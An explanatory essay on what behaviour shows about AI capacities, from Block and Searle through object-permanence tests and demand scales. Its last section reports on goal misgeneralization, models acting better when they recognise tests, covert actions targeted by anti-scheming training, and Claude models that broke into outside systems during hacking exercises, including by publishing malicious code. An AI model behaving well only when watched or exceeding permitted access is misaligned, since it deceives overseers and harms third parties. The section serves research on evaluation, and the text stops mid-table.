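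Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail his test for that reason, but he thought this possibility would not matter if a machine passed. He meant passing to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary. The best-known objection is that a machine could pass without thinking.

### Block's table of conversations

That objection comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He begins by removing the human judge, because people are too easily fooled. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it. Block therefore considers a stricter definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

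He then imagines a machine that fits the definition. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team lists all those in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and stores the list in the machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

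The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks, then everything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. There are finitely many conversations of a given length, so a machine could in principle store a sensible reply for every point in every one of them.
3. That machine would have the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks, for conversations of that length.
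4. The machine would not be intelligent.
5. Therefore intelligence is something more than that capacity.

Most of the dispute is about the second and fourth premises. To support the fourth, Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks up what its programmers thought of. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of his play is theirs.

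Jones is relying on the grandmasters' skill, and a tester could expose him by making him play one grandmaster alone. Cutting Block's machine off from its programmers would not expose it, because they finished their work before the conversation started. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by a cosmic accident. He thinks its processing is too elementary for it to count as intelligent.

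Block refutes only the claim that sensible behaviour is all there is to intelligence. Behaviour can still be excellent evidence of intelligence if machines like his are rare or impossible. He also avoids mechanistic chauvinism, because he doesn't require intelligent systems to work as people do. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information very differently. He rules out one kind of processing but doesn't say what the right kinds have in common.

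One objection to the second premise is that the table would be too big to build. Block supposes that an hour-long test involves 100 sentences and that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition.

This is a good reply to people who offer a definition, but many who judge systems by their behaviour don't offer one. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo (2022) describes an intelligent system as one whose behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and responsive to past experience. Coelho Mollo wants a concept that researchers on animals and machines can share, and doubts that intuitions about a physically impossible machine should count for much against it.

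### Adding from a book

Nobody knows exactly what a table of conversations would have to contain. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque therefore replaces conversation with arithmetic, where the entries are easy to count. He imagines a room containing a person who cannot add. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the total using a book.

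A person using Book A takes the first number on the list as the chapter, the second as the section, the third as the subsection, and so on, until they find the total and copy it out. They are not adding, even if they have memorised the whole book.

Each number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque assumes that the universe has 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, far more than the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ for the observable universe. Even then, every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ totals.

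| Numbers to add | Entries in a complete table |
|---|---|
| Two one-digit numbers | 10² |
| Two six-digit numbers | 10¹² |
| Two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ |
| Twenty ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰⁰ |

Levesque put the third of these at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. No way of printing the book would make the fourth feasible. For example, the order of the numbers does not affect the total, so the person could sort each list first and the book would need only the sorted lists. That would shrink the book by a factor of at most 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and leave more than 10¹⁸¹ entries. An incomplete book would not help either, because one with 10²⁰ entries would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

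Book B, by contrast, is the size of a pamphlet. It has a table with the sums of all 100 pairs of single digits, and instructions for using the table one column at a time. To add 7 to 158, the person looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, so the last digit is 5. They look up the remaining 1 with the 5 of 158 and find 06, so the next digit is 6. Then they look up 0 and 1 and find 01, so the first digit is 1 and the answer is 165. Adding twenty ten-digit numbers this way takes 600 look-ups, whereas doing it in a single look-up would take a table of 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque says that anyone who memorised Book B would know how to add, even if they never realised that the marks were numbers.

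### What the count of entries establishes

Suppose a system gives the right total for nearly every list of twenty ten-digit numbers, with no outside help. There are too many such lists for it to have stored the totals, so it must have some procedure that covers vastly more cases than it stores. This conclusion about the system's internal workings depends only on its behaviour and a limit on its memory.

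The count does not show which procedure the system has. Levesque also describes a Book C, which relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The person works through the list by using the device repeatedly, which amounts to column addition with 10¹⁰ digit symbols instead of ten. A person with Book B would give the same answer to every list as a person with Book C, and a system that worked with remainders could too.

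Book C also has an enormous table, so the size of the table cannot separate adding from looking up. Levesque thinks the difference is generality. With perhaps one more page, Book B would work for any list of numbers of any length, but Book A cannot be extended in this way. He would not say that someone knew how to add if they had memorised the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers and could only recall them one at a time. He would call any procedure addition, however bizarre, if it takes the numbers apart, works for any list and draws on no other source of information.

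The last condition matters because a large range of correct answers rules out memorising but not getting the answers from someone else who can add. Levesque forbids the person in the room to use a calculator or phone a friend. Clever Hans relied on cues from his questioner, so he could answer any question that the questioner could.

A similar count applies to conversation. Llama 3.1 70B, the language model underlying Centaur, has about 7 × 10¹⁰ adjustable parameters, far too few to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. It must therefore produce replies in some more general way, though it may also use a good deal of memorised text. Block suggested that a much smaller table with tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions.

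Block also imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in someone's body and so predicts what that person would type. The count does not exclude this computer, because it could continue for a decade with the same equipment it needed for an hour. Block thinks that it would arguably not be intelligent either, but he admits that he has not fully argued the point, and the intuition is weaker than it is for a table.

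### The Chinese Room

Levesque's real target is an argument in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself in a room with rules in English for responding to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Some critics replied that the whole system of man and rules understands it. Searle answered that even if he memorised the rules and did everything in his head, he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

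Levesque objects that this depends on the rules. Someone could memorise Book A without learning to add, but only Book B could exist, and anyone who memorised it would learn to add. Because a long, unrestricted conversation is much more complicated than a list of twenty numbers, he concludes that anyone who memorised rules good enough for the conversation would learn Chinese.

This last step is less convincing than the rest. Knowing that the marks are numbers hardly matters for adding, but knowing that a certain symbol means "hamburger" does seem to matter for understanding a story, and Searle says he would lack that knowledge whatever the rules were. Levesque has good reason to say that the rules must do more than look up answers, but he has not shown that following them would amount to understanding.

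### Harnad's ladder of tests

In *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, Harnad (1994) accepts Searle's argument against purely verbal tests and responds by requiring more behaviour. He ranks tests by how much of a person's ability a system must match.

| Level | What the system must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | Some part of what people can do, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything people can do with words, in a lifelong correspondence |
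| T3 | All of that, and everything people can do with objects in the world |
| T4 | All of that, and the internal workings of the brain down to its molecules |

Fewer kinds of system could succeed at higher levels. Harnad compares t1 to modelling only a plane's ability to fall or to coast along the ground, which would tell engineers little about flight. The evolved robots, the X-ray classifiers, the robot arms and Centaur are all at t1, where many different mechanisms can produce the same success.

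A lifelong pen-pal already has to do more than handle words. If the other person sends photographs and the pen-pal can never comment on them, that person will start to get suspicious. Many models now accept images, but Asadi and colleagues found that models often described medical images nobody had sent, and a pen-pal who did that would also raise suspicion.

Harnad also thinks that words need a connection to things. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one meaningless symbol to another. A robot that could pick out horses and stripes could connect those words to things, and could then learn "zebra" from its definition as a striped horse.

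Stevan Harnad does not ask for more than T3, a test that a robot passes if its words and actions are indistinguishable from a person's, because people attribute minds to one another without inspecting brains, and nobody knows which details of the brain are relevant. He concedes that a robot could pass T3 and still have no experiences, but doubts that this would happen.

In the title of his paper, Harnad uses "piggy-back" to ask whether a mind, in the sense of conscious experience, comes along with the verbal and bodily abilities that a system really has. He says that we can only hope so. The word has a different sense when applied to Clever Hans, whose success depended on a capacity other than the one his audience credited him with.

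### Attributing what best explains the behaviour

Palminteri and Wu argue for relying on behaviour without defining the mind as behaviour. They propose attributing consciousness to a system when doing so helps explain and predict what the system does. They point out that scientists cannot observe another person's consciousness either and have always inferred it from what people do and report.

One reply to Block is that his machine would need an impossible amount of memory. Another is that it would take so long to find each response that a scientist could reject it for its slowness alone. The second reply is weaker, because Block also describes a version that stores conversations as a branching tree. That machine would follow one branch after each remark without searching the others, although in a store of that size the right branch might be very far away.

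Palminteri and Wu do not think fluent conversation is enough to show that a system is conscious. They use Bayes' theorem, so the conclusion depends on how plausible consciousness was beforehand and how likely the behaviour would be without it. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being conscious, and conscious systems describe their feelings convincingly 90% of the time. If systems that are not conscious did so only 0.1% of the time, a convincing description would raise the probability of consciousness to 99%. But training on human writing may lead a language model to produce such descriptions whether or not it is conscious. If systems that are not conscious also do so 90% of the time, the probability stays at 10%. Palminteri and Wu think current language models are very likely not conscious, and they recommend tests that target a specific process.

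The opposing view is that researchers must also examine a system's internal organisation. Some researchers look for features that theories of consciousness treat as essential, such as a particular kind of feedback. Palminteri and Wu agree that finding the right organisation could be sufficient, but they don't think it should be required, because the theories are disputed and large networks are too opaque. Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that there are hard limits to what researchers can infer about intelligence from behaviour, and that they should uncover the mechanisms instead of pursuing high scores.

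Opacity is less of a worry for narrower capacities. Zhang and colleagues cut a single connection in the robot-control model π0.5 and learned from the result that the model could locate a moved object. They did not need a complete account of the network. Researchers can treat such a finding as another observation that an explanation has to fit, as Palminteri and Wu do with brain recordings.

It is still disputed whether internal evidence is ever necessary. It seems necessary in the case Harding and Sharadin concede, where two capacities lead to the same behaviour in every condition. Choosing the more human-like explanation from behaviour alone would then be the ascription fallacy.

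Whether perfect behaviour is enough also depends on the claim. Over a stated range, it would be enough for a claim about results, but not for a claim about the method. Block's machine can hold a sensible conversation for an hour, and a person with Book A could produce correct totals, so both have a capacity in the sense of something they reliably do. But the machine lacks intelligence, and the person lacks the ability to add, if those terms imply something about how the results are produced.

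### The distance between perfect behaviour and a finite test

Even a claim about results goes beyond what any tester observes. *On Our Best Behaviour* (Levesque, 2014) distinguishes intelligent behaviour from a good imitation produced by tricks. The two can look identical in a short enough test.

Random questions are a good defence against some tricks. A system that correctly answers a fraction *f* of the questions in a range will pass a test of *n* random ones with probability *fⁿ*. The incomplete Book A, with its 10²⁰ entries, would almost certainly fail on the first list.

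They are a poor defence against rare failures. Imagine a system that adds two ten-digit numbers correctly unless it has to carry a 1 through six or more columns in a row that each add up to 9. Each such column has a probability of 1 in 10. The column that produces the 1 must add up to at least 10, which has a probability of 0.45, and it can be any of the last four. The system therefore fails on

4 × 0.45 × (1/10)⁶ = 0.0000018

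of all sums, or about two in a million. It would pass a test of 1,000 random sums 99.8% of the time. Yet a tester who asked for 9,999,999,999 + 1 would find the fault at once.

The tester has to think of that sum, which is easier for someone who suspects that the system has trouble with carrying. Examining the system's internal workings might raise that suspicion. Conversation is even harder to test, because nobody can draw a random sample from all possible conversations, and the questions a tester thinks of are likely to resemble those in the model's training text.

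## Inferring object permanence from a pattern of successes and failures

The pattern of a system's errors can be more informative than the number of errors. Researchers have based a statistical method on this idea and tried it on *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. This capacity is hard to test by itself, because an agent that finds a hidden reward must also have seen it, remembered where it was and reached it.

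### Hiding a reward in a simulated arena

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena for experiments adapted from research on animals and young children. An agent sees the arena from its own viewpoint and can only move and turn. It has to collect green or yellow rewards before time runs out, while avoiding red areas called lava. The arena's object-permanence battery, O-PIAAGETS, includes these three types of task:

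- In the cup task, a reward drops behind one of three walls. The agent chooses a ramp and cannot come back if it chooses the wrong one.
- In the grid task, a reward drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes.
- In the chick task, based on experiments with day-old chicks, a reward rolls away and ends up behind a wall. In some versions the lights go out before it gets there, so the agent has to work out which wall it is behind.

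An agent without object permanence could still pass some of these tasks. It might

- go to the place where it last saw the reward,
- go behind the largest wall,
- repeat a movement that earned rewards in training, such as going forward and then left, or
- pick a ramp at random and be lucky.

An agent that has object permanence could also fail. It might

- steer badly and run out of time or hit the lava,
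- overlook small rewards,
- forget the place on the way there, or
- tend to turn to one side wherever the reward is.

An animal can fail a test of object permanence even if it has the capacity. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early studies in which an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Researchers later found that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

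### Comparing hidden and visible rewards

The battery therefore includes control tasks with much the same layout but a visible reward. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave both kinds of task to 30 children aged four to seven and to several artificial agents. One agent had no memory and followed a few fixed rules for approaching visible rewards, avoiding lava and going around walls. The others included several versions of Dreamer, a system that learns from rewards and builds an internal model of its surroundings.

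| | Cup, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47% | 61% | 71% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Fixed rules, no memory | 42% | 11% | 58% | 4% | 68% | 49% |
| Dreamer 3 | 1% | 0% | 70% | 6% | 41% | 21% |
| Dreamer 4 | 6% | 7% | 21% | 6% | 27% | 25% |

In the grid task, Dreamer 3 did as well as the children when it could see the reward, but it nearly always failed when the reward was hidden. Poor steering can't explain that difference, though poor memory might. Its failures in the cup task are no evidence about object permanence, because it also failed there when the reward was in plain view.

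The agent without memory passed almost half of the hidden chick tasks, presumably because going around the walls often brought the reward into view. Like the results of the simple baselines discussed earlier, this shows that a moderate score on these tasks is weak evidence of object permanence. Dreamer 4 and the children each did about as well on the chick task when the reward was hidden as when it was visible. But Dreamer 4 had trained on some of the hidden tasks and still scored lower than the agent without memory. Voudouris and colleagues found robust object permanence only in the children.

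### Measurement layouts

Comparing pairs of tasks by hand becomes difficult when many abilities affect the result. Voudouris, in *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven on winding and straight roads, in fog and in clear weather. A tester could use its successes and failures to estimate separately how well it handles bends and fog.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, developed a general method for this. A *measurement layout* describes each task by its demands and each agent by its capabilities, and specifies how the two determine the chance of success. In simplified form, for a task with two demands *d₁* and *d₂* and an agent with capabilities *a₁* and *a₂*,

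P(success) = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This function is 0.5 when the capability equals the demand, and approaches 1 as the capability exceeds the demand and 0 as it falls short. The two factors are multiplied because neither capability can make up for the lack of the other. An agent that knows exactly where the reward is still fails if it can't get there. The full layouts also allow for biases, such as a preference for turning right, and for noise.

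Suppose that tasks differ in the distance to the reward and in the number of possible hiding places, and that these numbers are the demands on navigation and object permanence. One invented agent, the navigator, has a navigation ability of 11 and an object-permanence ability of 5. Another, the tracker, has 5 and 11. When the distance is 8 and there are two hiding places, their chances are

navigator: σ(11 − 8) × σ(5 − 2) = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.91

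tracker: σ(5 − 8) × σ(11 − 2) = 0.05 × 1.00 ≈ 0.05

| Distance | Hiding places | Navigator passes | Tracker passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 95% | 95% |
| 8 | 2 | 91% | 5% |
| 2 | 8 | 5% | 91% |
| 8 | 8 | 5% | 5% |

If each kind of task is equally common, both agents score 49%. A tester who knows only their results can use Bayes' theorem to infer their abilities, starting with every level of ability equally likely and then giving more weight to the levels that make the observed passes and failures more probable. A pass on a nearby reward with eight hiding places is about 19 times as likely from the tracker as from the navigator. A pass on the easiest tasks is equally likely from either agent, so it doesn't help distinguish them. An agent that passed about half the tasks in every row would fit neither profile, and the tester would attribute most of its results to noise.

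In the layout, object permanence is a matter of degree, whereas psychologists usually discuss it as present or absent. The demand on it depends on how long the reward is out of sight and how many places it could be in. An agent that knows hidden things still exist, but gets confused when there are many hiding places, therefore receives a lower score for object permanence.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

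Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 contestants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for artificial agents. They used 69 simple tasks that did not test object permanence, and estimated only navigation, eyesight, side bias and noise. Two contestants with similar scores show what the profiles add:

| Contestant | Tasks passed | Navigation (maximum 5.3) | Eyesight (maximum 1.9) |
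|---|---|---|---|
| daydayup | 52% | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 0.7 ± 0.5 |
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.5 ± 0.7 | 1.3 ± 0.4 |

Small rewards seem to have been the main problem for daydayup, and distant rewards the main problem for AirbrainNM. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few tasks.

The researchers then hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. For contestants that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the profiles gave better predictions than the overall success rate did. But nobody could check whether the profiles were correct, because the contestants' real abilities were unknown.

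### Agents with known abilities

The researchers split into two teams to create agents with known abilities. Team A invented 30 agents and used simple rules, such as "passes 95% of tasks, but only 10% of those with lava", to generate their results on 2,188 tasks. Team B received the results without the rules, built a measurement layout and tried to work out what each agent could do.

| Kind of agent | Number | Example | Team B's diagnosis |
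|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Passes half of all tasks at random | All correct |
| Object permanence with one weakness | 11 | Often fails when there is lava | Mostly correct |
| Succeeds only in some types of task | 12 | Passes cup tasks but not grid or chick tasks | Partly correct |
| Imitates object permanence | 2 | Goes to where it last saw the reward | Both wrong |

Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in its estimates of object permanence was 0.28 overall and 0.13 for the 13 agents that Team A had built using only features in Team B's layout.

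Agents with known abilities are a strong check on a test because they can reveal whether it credits agents with a capacity they lack or denies them one they have. A simple baseline that lacks object permanence can reveal only the first error. Team A's set also included agents that had object permanence but failed for other reasons, so it could show whether the method would wrongly conclude that they lacked it.

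They also show why good predictions are not enough. Agent 23 could do the cup tasks and simple navigation but failed the grid and chick tasks. Team B's layout left out task type but included platforms, which were present in the other object-permanence tasks and absent from the cup tasks. Team B therefore inferred that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. This mistaken profile still predicted new results almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.250 for a prediction based on the agent's overall success rate. The method itself had relied on a shortcut, because platforms and task type were correlated in the battery. A cup task with a platform would have exposed the mistake.

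Burden later argued that prediction is a core purpose of evaluation. A wrong diagnosis that still yields accurate predictions may be enough for someone who will use an agent only on tasks like those in the battery, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know whether the agent has object permanence or who plans to use it elsewhere.

The check has limits. Team A generated the passes and failures directly instead of running an agent in the arena, and a real agent may fail in less orderly ways. Both teams also knew the battery and the general kinds of ability and bias involved. The 75% therefore probably reflects how well the method works when its assumptions are roughly right more than how well it would work on an unfamiliar system.

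### The agents that fooled the method

Agents 15 and 16 always went to where they had last seen the reward. This works in the cup and grid tasks, because the reward stays where it disappeared, but it fails in some chick tasks, where the reward changes direction while the lights are out. An agent that follows this rule remembers a place but does not work out where an unseen object might have gone.

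Team B concluded that both agents had object permanence. Agent 15's estimated ability was 50, the same as that of an agent that passed everything, with about the same certainty. Agent 15 had failed only about 1% of the tasks, and the layout could treat those failures as noise.

The failures were all in the chick tasks, of which only 36 tested object permanence. Suppose an agent with object permanence passes 95% of such tasks. An agent that follows the rule of going to the last-seen place always fails when that place is wrong, so each of these failures is 1/0.05, or 20, times as likely from the rule as from object permanence. Two failures multiply the odds in favor of the rule by 400. The results were therefore enough to reveal that Agent 15 was using the rule, but Team B's layout included neither the rule nor any feature that recorded whether the reward had moved unseen.

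Leaving a relevant feature out of the layout can also lead the method to attribute failures to the wrong cause. Agent 8 usually failed when the wall hiding the reward was bright green. The layout did not include colour, and Team B wrongly inferred that the agent had a slight weakness with lava.

### Rating what a question demands

Language models answer questions about almost anything, so researchers cannot describe the demands of those questions in terms of distance or hiding places. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each scale has a written guide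 with examples for every level.

The language model GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. They estimated each model's ability on a scale as the level at which it had a 50% chance of success. For each level, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher than that level.

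In a 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues explain the advantage of an ability estimate over an average score. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly, which corresponded to an ability of 4.3. If the test had contained many more copies of the hardest questions, the score would have fallen below 40%, but the ability would still have been 4.3.

The ratings also help explain why one model can seem both good and bad at reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, whose typical questions demand 2 or less on each of these scales, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, whose questions demand around 4 or 5. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, partly because those questions also require a lot of scientific knowledge.

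Zhou and colleagues asked whether 20 existing tests measured what their designers claimed. They required a test to have a wide range of demands on the intended abilities and low demands on everything else. None met both conditions. For example, the designers of a civil-service examination claimed that it measured logical reasoning, but only its demands on knowledge of applied and social sciences varied enough to meet the threshold.

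### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question ratings and the model's earlier results. They scored the predictions by AUC, as in the X-ray studies, where guessing would give 0.5.

| What the classifier had to predict | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
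| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Whole tests left out of training | 0.75 |

A language model trained to make predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on new ones. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over between tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and was measured on new questions from familiar tasks. On tasks left out of training, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.85.

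These results support the ratings more than the ability profiles, because the classifiers used the ratings directly, without needing the estimated abilities. Agent 23 also shows that a wrong profile can predict well. The language-model study had no equivalent of Team A's agents, whose abilities were known, so it could not check its ability estimates against known values.

Another problem is that a model may not need the ability that a question is rated as requiring. The preprint suggests that a well-known puzzle about false beliefs might rate 4 for understanding other minds. In the puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the model must say where Sally will look for it. A model familiar with the puzzle could answer without that understanding. In a similar test, someone sees a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Voudouris describes language models that passed this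 test but gave the same answer when the bag was transparent.

The scale for unusual questions gives familiar questions a low rating, which helps to show when memorisation may explain a success. Zhou and colleagues did better than Team B in this respect, because they included memorisation in their model as an important rival explanation. But the scale only estimates how likely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, and cannot show whether a particular system remembered it.

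Other researchers have started using the scales. *Scales++* (2025) applies 16 of them to choosing smaller sets of test questions. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since the first version. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, already answered some level 5 questions correctly, so measuring current models would require harder questions and probably higher levels. The scales also cover only text, so they cannot yet assess an agent in Animal-AI.

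### Rivals that are missing from the model

Other methods look for abilities in the data instead of choosing them beforehand. The ADeLe Team points out that such studies of language models have found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and tests. Choosing the scales first avoids this instability, but researchers using demand scales or measurement layouts can't identify a capacity or shortcut that they left out. Its effects appear as noise or as a change in some other ability.

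If the battery had contained only cup and grid tasks, an agent that went to where it last saw the object would have had the same pattern of results as one with object permanence, no matter how many tasks it did.

The best reply is that researchers can design a new task once somebody has named the rival. The object-permanence battery already does this for two rules:

| How the agent chooses | Cup and grid tasks | Chick tasks with the lights out |
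|---|---|---|
| Works out where the hidden reward is | Passes | Passes |
| Goes to where it last saw the reward | Passes | Often fails |
| Goes behind the largest wall | Usually fails | Often passes |

An agent that does well in both columns is probably not following either rule alone. It could still be combining them, going to the place where it last saw the reward unless the lights have gone out, and behind the largest wall if they have. Researchers could test for this by rolling the reward towards the smaller of two walls that are both large enough to hide it. Someone could then propose a rule with another exception.

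Some of these proposals deserve more weight than others. An agent that has never experienced a blackout is unlikely to have learned a special rule for one, so success the first time the lights go out would be good evidence against the combined rule. It would be weaker evidence if the agent had practised on similar tasks, because training could have rewarded that special rule.

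## Safe behaviour in tests that may rest on something other than good aims

Developers also test AI systems for *dispositions*, meaning what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. They want to know whether a system pursues the intended goal and will behave safely once people rely on it. Good conduct in a test is weak evidence of a good disposition if something else would produce the same conduct. The system may have learned a different goal that coincides with the intended one in the test, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. It may also behave safely only because it is not yet able to do much harm.

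### An agent that had learned to go right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent got a reward only for touching the coin. A computer generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes. It learned to reach the coin reliably.

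The researchers then put the coin at random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles. It could still get through a level, but it had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. Under their formal definition, the agent must get little reward in the new conditions, and its behaviour there must be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is a mechanism with no goal. The second condition excludes an agent that moves aimlessly when the coin is moved.

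A success rate without a baseline for comparison might have hidden the problem. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character crossing the level often runs into the coin on the way. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned not to die or get stuck.

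When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. If an agent that ignores coins still hits about 55% of the randomly placed ones, going right would have failed in only about 0.9% of all training levels, which was apparently enough to make a difference. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere.

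Other games needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. Letting the cheese appear in a wider area during training helped, but the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large.

In another maze, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. The training did not settle whether the goal was the colour or the shape, because both predicted the reward equally well. When the researchers then offered the agent a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 attempts.

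### Recognising a test

The CoinRun agent behaved differently when the coin moved, but it did not detect that it was being tested. Language models often do detect this, an ability called *test recognition* or evaluation awareness, which is another possible explanation for their good conduct in tests.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both models and people did better with transcripts of a model acting as an agent than with ordinary chats.

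Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, reports that the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. It generally behaved unusually well after saying so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations related to recognising tests, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases.

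In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But recognising a test also made the model less likely to act covertly, so the researchers could not rule out that test recognition accounted for part of the improvement.

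A simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose that a language model recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests, as in real use, it misbehaves at rate *q*. The tester then observes misbehaviour at the rate

(1 − r) × q

If *r* is 0.9 and *q* is 5%, the tester sees misbehaviour in 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would make the tester more certain of the 0.5% figure, which would still be wrong for real use.

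METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised this worry about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which tested whether the model has aims its developers would not want. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

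Test recognition is harder to correct for because it can make models behave either better or worse. A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may behave worse because it expects its actions to have no real victims.

### Models that were told the internet was simulated

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a computer and retrieve secret information. Developers use these exercises to measure hacking ability, so they run the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during such exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

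In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined the incidents in more detail and disclosed a fourth. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a package of harmful code on PyPI, a public site for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies scanning for such packages. One of these companies' systems leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter that company's database.

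Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote. The same caution applies to a model's account of how it adds.

The company's researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing each piece separately to other copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in its reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore tell real systems from simulated ones, at least when it saw the evidence in isolation, but it hardly used that capacity during the task.

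The researchers also edited the original record of what the models had seen or written, then restarted the models from points in that record. This tests counterfactually whether the models' beliefs about the setting affect their behaviour.

| Model | Change to the record | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the system was real | Acted outside the exercise about as often as before |
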